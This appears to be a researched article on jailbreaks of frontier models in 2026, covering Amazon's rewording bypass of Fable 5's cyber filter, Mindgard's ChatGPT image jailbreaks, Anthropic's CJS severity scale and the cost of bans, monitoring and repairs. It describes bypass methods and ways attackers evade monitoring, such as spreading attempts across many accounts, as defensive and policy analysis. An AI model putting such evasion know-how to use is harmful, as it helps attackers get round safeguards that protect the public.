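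Moussouris denied that Amazon had found a guardrail bypass at all. People who defend software need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests for it, which she called the most valuable thing AI can do for them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt defenders while Chinese models were improving. Moussouris reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, but the letter's signatories included people from Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic.

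Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what the filter was for. Fable 5 refused one wording of the request but answered another, revealing much the same information, so the researchers did get past a guardrail. But they obtained mostly routine defensive work, which Anthropic says the filter blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it doesn't show that the same rewording would have failed on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Answering that would have required a test on software with flaws that were much harder to find, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe one. The government's question was reasonable, but nothing published shows that the technique gave anyone the abilities the government feared.

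Other people claimed to have broken Fable 5 by different means. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator said he used tricks including lookalike characters and fictional stories, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic publicly disputed such a claim within days of the launch. On 30 June the company classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, meaning it reached only into the safety margin or slightly beyond, and said nobody had yet found a universal one.

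### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 tries, so the remaining 1% is harmless only if Anthropic is right about how little the model gives away. The 99% figure is also a static result for one known technique. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic,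 found both extraordinarily strong.

The fix caused more false positives in everyday coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is accurate, she was wrong about the specific technique, but she was right that defenders would get a weaker model. Two months later, Fable 5.1 had looser rules on searching source code, so anyone who asked directly could get much of what Amazon's researchers had obtained by rewording a request.

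Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks promptly, and to let the government test each repair. These measures should make a last-minute confrontation less likely. They do not settle how bad a jailbreak has to be before a government steps in, and Anthropic proposed a rating scale to help decide this.

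### A scale for severity

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking and scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
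|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | Already public |

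The sum of the four scores places the jailbreak in one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. With G for capability gain, B for breadth, W for ease of weaponisation and D for discoverability, the rule is

starting level = CJS-0 if G = 0; otherwise the level for G + B + W + D

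The people rating the jailbreak may raise the starting level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, they may raise it if the weakness will take a long time to patch or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been well above zero, so all four axes would have counted. If the technique worked only on that one flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, which could make the sum look too low. But the draft allows raters to raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough, and it gives a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as an example.

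If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 however easy it is to use. The model's output is the same as in the earlier case, but this attacker could have got it elsewhere.

At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks would rate CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

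By this rule, Amazon's technique would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. The rule is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but it suits the company that wrote it. It also makes the difference between no capability gain and a small one unusually important. A technique that is public, broad and easy to use falls at the bottom of the scale if its capability gain is zero, but a gain of one point makes its high scores on all the other axes count. The dispute in June was over whether there was any capability gain.

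The baseline also rises whenever another company releases a stronger model with weak guardrails. A jailbreak could then drop to CJS-0 even though it enables the same harm as before, because the scale measures only how much a jailbreak adds to the danger from tools that are already available.

### Support and criticism

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, support the draft and want other companies to join and extend it to other catastrophic risks. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they object that AI companies still grade jailbreaks of their own models, even though admitting to a serious one damages their reputation. They want an independent expert to hear appeals, and statistics to be published on how often a company overrules that expert.

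Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government set its agencies' repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, even though the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected computer. The government has since switched to a method that includes such factors. The CJS scale similarly leaves out context, even though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter's author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, to run the standard. He helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, so he is not a neutral judge of who should run it, but the point about context still holds.

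Other scales weigh the same facts differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

0DIN adds 4 points to a technique's score if it works on every model tested, and 0.65 if it works on only one of five vendors and one of ten models. On Anthropic's scale, a rating may instead be lower if many models can produce the same output, because the attacker gains less from any one of them. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding whether one company should withdraw its model.

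In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so companies are still writing the system that would grade their own models. The system rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so the approach has spread beyond the original partners.

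### ChatGPT's image filters

While the government and Anthropic argued over Fable 5, OpenAI was dealing with a jailbreak of ChatGPT. The British security company Mindgard had slightly altered a popular joke prompt, and ChatGPT responded with sexualised and extremely violent images, though the prompt did not ask for either or name any subject. The BBC reported the finding in June 2026, in an article republished by MyJoyOnline.

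Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced additional safeguards against prompts of this type. Mindgard made further small changes and still obtained disturbing images.

Researchers had also got around an earlier fix. In January, Mindgard found that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of real people. It told OpenAI on the 28th and published the finding on 19 February, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June the researchers showed the BBC a new image made by a different method.

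Mindgard makes money by finding such weaknesses, and the report gives no success rate, so it is unclear how much harder OpenAI's changes made the attack. But the BBC saw some of the images, and OpenAI did not dispute that its model could produce them. The repairs most likely kept failing because each one covered little beyond the wording in the report. OpenAI's repairs also did not protect users of other chatbots. In July the same jailbreak worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

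OpenAI kept ChatGPT available. In September it released a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.5, whose safeguards have the same foundations as its predecessor's, with some additions for new risks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

In these two cases, the official response depended little on how easy the jailbreak was to use. Mindgard's jailbreak was simple, close to a prompt that was already public, and produced content that OpenAI's rules clearly forbid. Amazon's produced mostly harmless work, but it raised the possibility of large-scale cyberattacks. The kind of harm also affects which defences can help. A violent or sexual image is harmful as soon as it is generated, so catching the user afterwards cannot undo the harm. A cyberattack usually takes many further steps, which gives the provider time to intervene.

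### What bans and monitoring cost an attacker

Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how much work it takes to find a prompt that succeeds. Defences that act after the first failure are meant to increase that work and shorten the time a successful prompt remains useful.

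Bans do this by charging the attacker for failed attempts. Suppose an automated search needs N queries at a price of c each. The filter flags a share f of them, the provider closes an account after b flags, and a new account costs a. The search then costs about

N × c + (N × f / b) × a

The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack cost only a few hundred dollars on accounts exempt from bans. By the earlier estimate, an attacker using ordinary accounts would need 3,300 of them for the same search, which would cost $66,000 at an assumed $20 each. If the provider closed accounts after 10 flags instead of 100, the accounts would cost $660,000.

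But a provider can't keep lowering the limit, because innocent people trigger filters too. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and a typical user has 1,000 exchanges a month. The average user gets 0.5 flags a month, and if the flags are independent, about one user in 5,800 gets five or more. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and has 5% flagged gets about 50 flags, so a limit of five separates attackers from typical users very well. It works much less well for a penetration tester or a virologist, whose ordinary questions may be flagged as often as an attacker's. A provider therefore needs people to review the flags, or some way to vet specialists in advance.

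The attacker can also spread the 1,000 attempts over 200 accounts. Each account then gets 0.25 flags on average, and almost none reaches five. To catch this, the provider needs batch-level monitoring, which looks across accounts for similar messages or shared payment details and internet addresses. The attacker then has to vary the wording and hide the links between accounts, which takes more work than opening new ones. The monitoring fails if the provider cannot connect the accounts.

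Using session history is an easier way to apply the same idea. Jain and colleagues found that repeated attempts are less likely to succeed when the model has access to the earlier ones. An attacker can easily get around this by starting a new conversation, unless the provider also keeps a record for the whole account.

None of these measures makes an attack much harder for someone who rarely triggers a flag. Many of the criminals in Cisco Talos's logs claimed to have permission and got help. An attacker can also develop a jailbreak on a model that nobody monitors and use only the finished version on the protected one. Jailbreaks that work on one model often fail on another, but each failure triggers only a few flags.

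### Monitoring and privacy

A provider has to see what customers write to monitor it, but many businesses pay for a promise that the provider will not keep their text. Anthropic required customers using Fable 5 to let it store their text for 30 days. In September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise to retain no data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

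If a provider doesn't keep the text of conversations, automated checks can still block a request or count flags as the text passes through, but investigators can't read it later. When a new jailbreak comes to light, a provider with 30 days of records can search them to find out who has already used it and what they obtained, while one without records can only watch for the next use. An attack takes about as much effort without records, but the attacker is less likely to be discovered afterwards.

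### Fast repairs and broad repairs

A repair makes an attacker pay again for access they already had. Suppose a jailbreak takes F hours to find and works for L weeks before the provider blocks it, and getting round each repair takes V hours. Keeping access for T weeks then takes roughly

F + (T / L − 1) × V

In the table, T is 10 weeks and F is 30 hours, the time a tester took to find the only serious weakness discovered in Anthropic's 2026 filter design. The other figures are invented.

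| | Rewording gets round the repair (V = 1 hour) | Attacker must start again (V = 30 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider repairs after 5 weeks | 31 hours | 60 hours |
| Provider repairs after 1 week | 39 hours | 300 hours |

A fast repair helps a great deal if it covers the whole type of attack, but very little if it covers only one wording. OpenAI's image filters seem to have been closer to the one-wording case (left-hand column). To cover the whole type (right-hand column), developers can generate many variations of a reported attack and train the classifier on all of them, as Sangfor does. They must also add similar harmless examples, or the repair will produce more false positives, as Anthropic's did in June.

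Google has argued that reporting programmes are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Sangfor's results support their view for attacks made in a single message. Google's view is more plausible for attacks that split a task into innocent questions, because there may be no distinctive text for a classifier to learn.

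Some providers do little to fix known jailbreaks. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a public jailbreak for the previous model worked on it unchanged, so an attacker only needed to look up the prompt. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every high-risk subject tested, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026).

Even the strongest models need repairs after release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July test, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a few days later that a universal jailbreak had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks.

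### Getting jailbreaks reported

A provider can repair only the jailbreaks it knows about. Bug bounties pay people to report them, so a criminal who wants to buy a jailbreak must outbid the provider. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, some people may sell them on the black market.

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where people can report jailbreaks that enable hacking. It also began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing,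 so it does little to stop people selling jailbreaks to criminals.

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but only to accepted participants, who must agree not to disclose any jailbreaks, even ones the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that such findings can be dangerous to publish, but they object that the agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum has set up a way for its members to share information, which could partly solve this problem if they use it.

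Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could later help prove negligence.

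They propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, alert every affected company at once and let the finder publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre, but it depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

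### Attackers who go elsewhere

All these defences depend on a provider that can see the traffic and change the system. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account that can be suspended, leaves no history with the developer and can ignore any later fix.

Even among commercial chatbots, a ban may only send the attacker to a competitor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, compared with at least $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. An attacker who needs only what the cheaper models can do has little reason to try to get past Anthropic's bans and repairs. The extra cost mainly deters people who need an ability that only the best-guarded models have.
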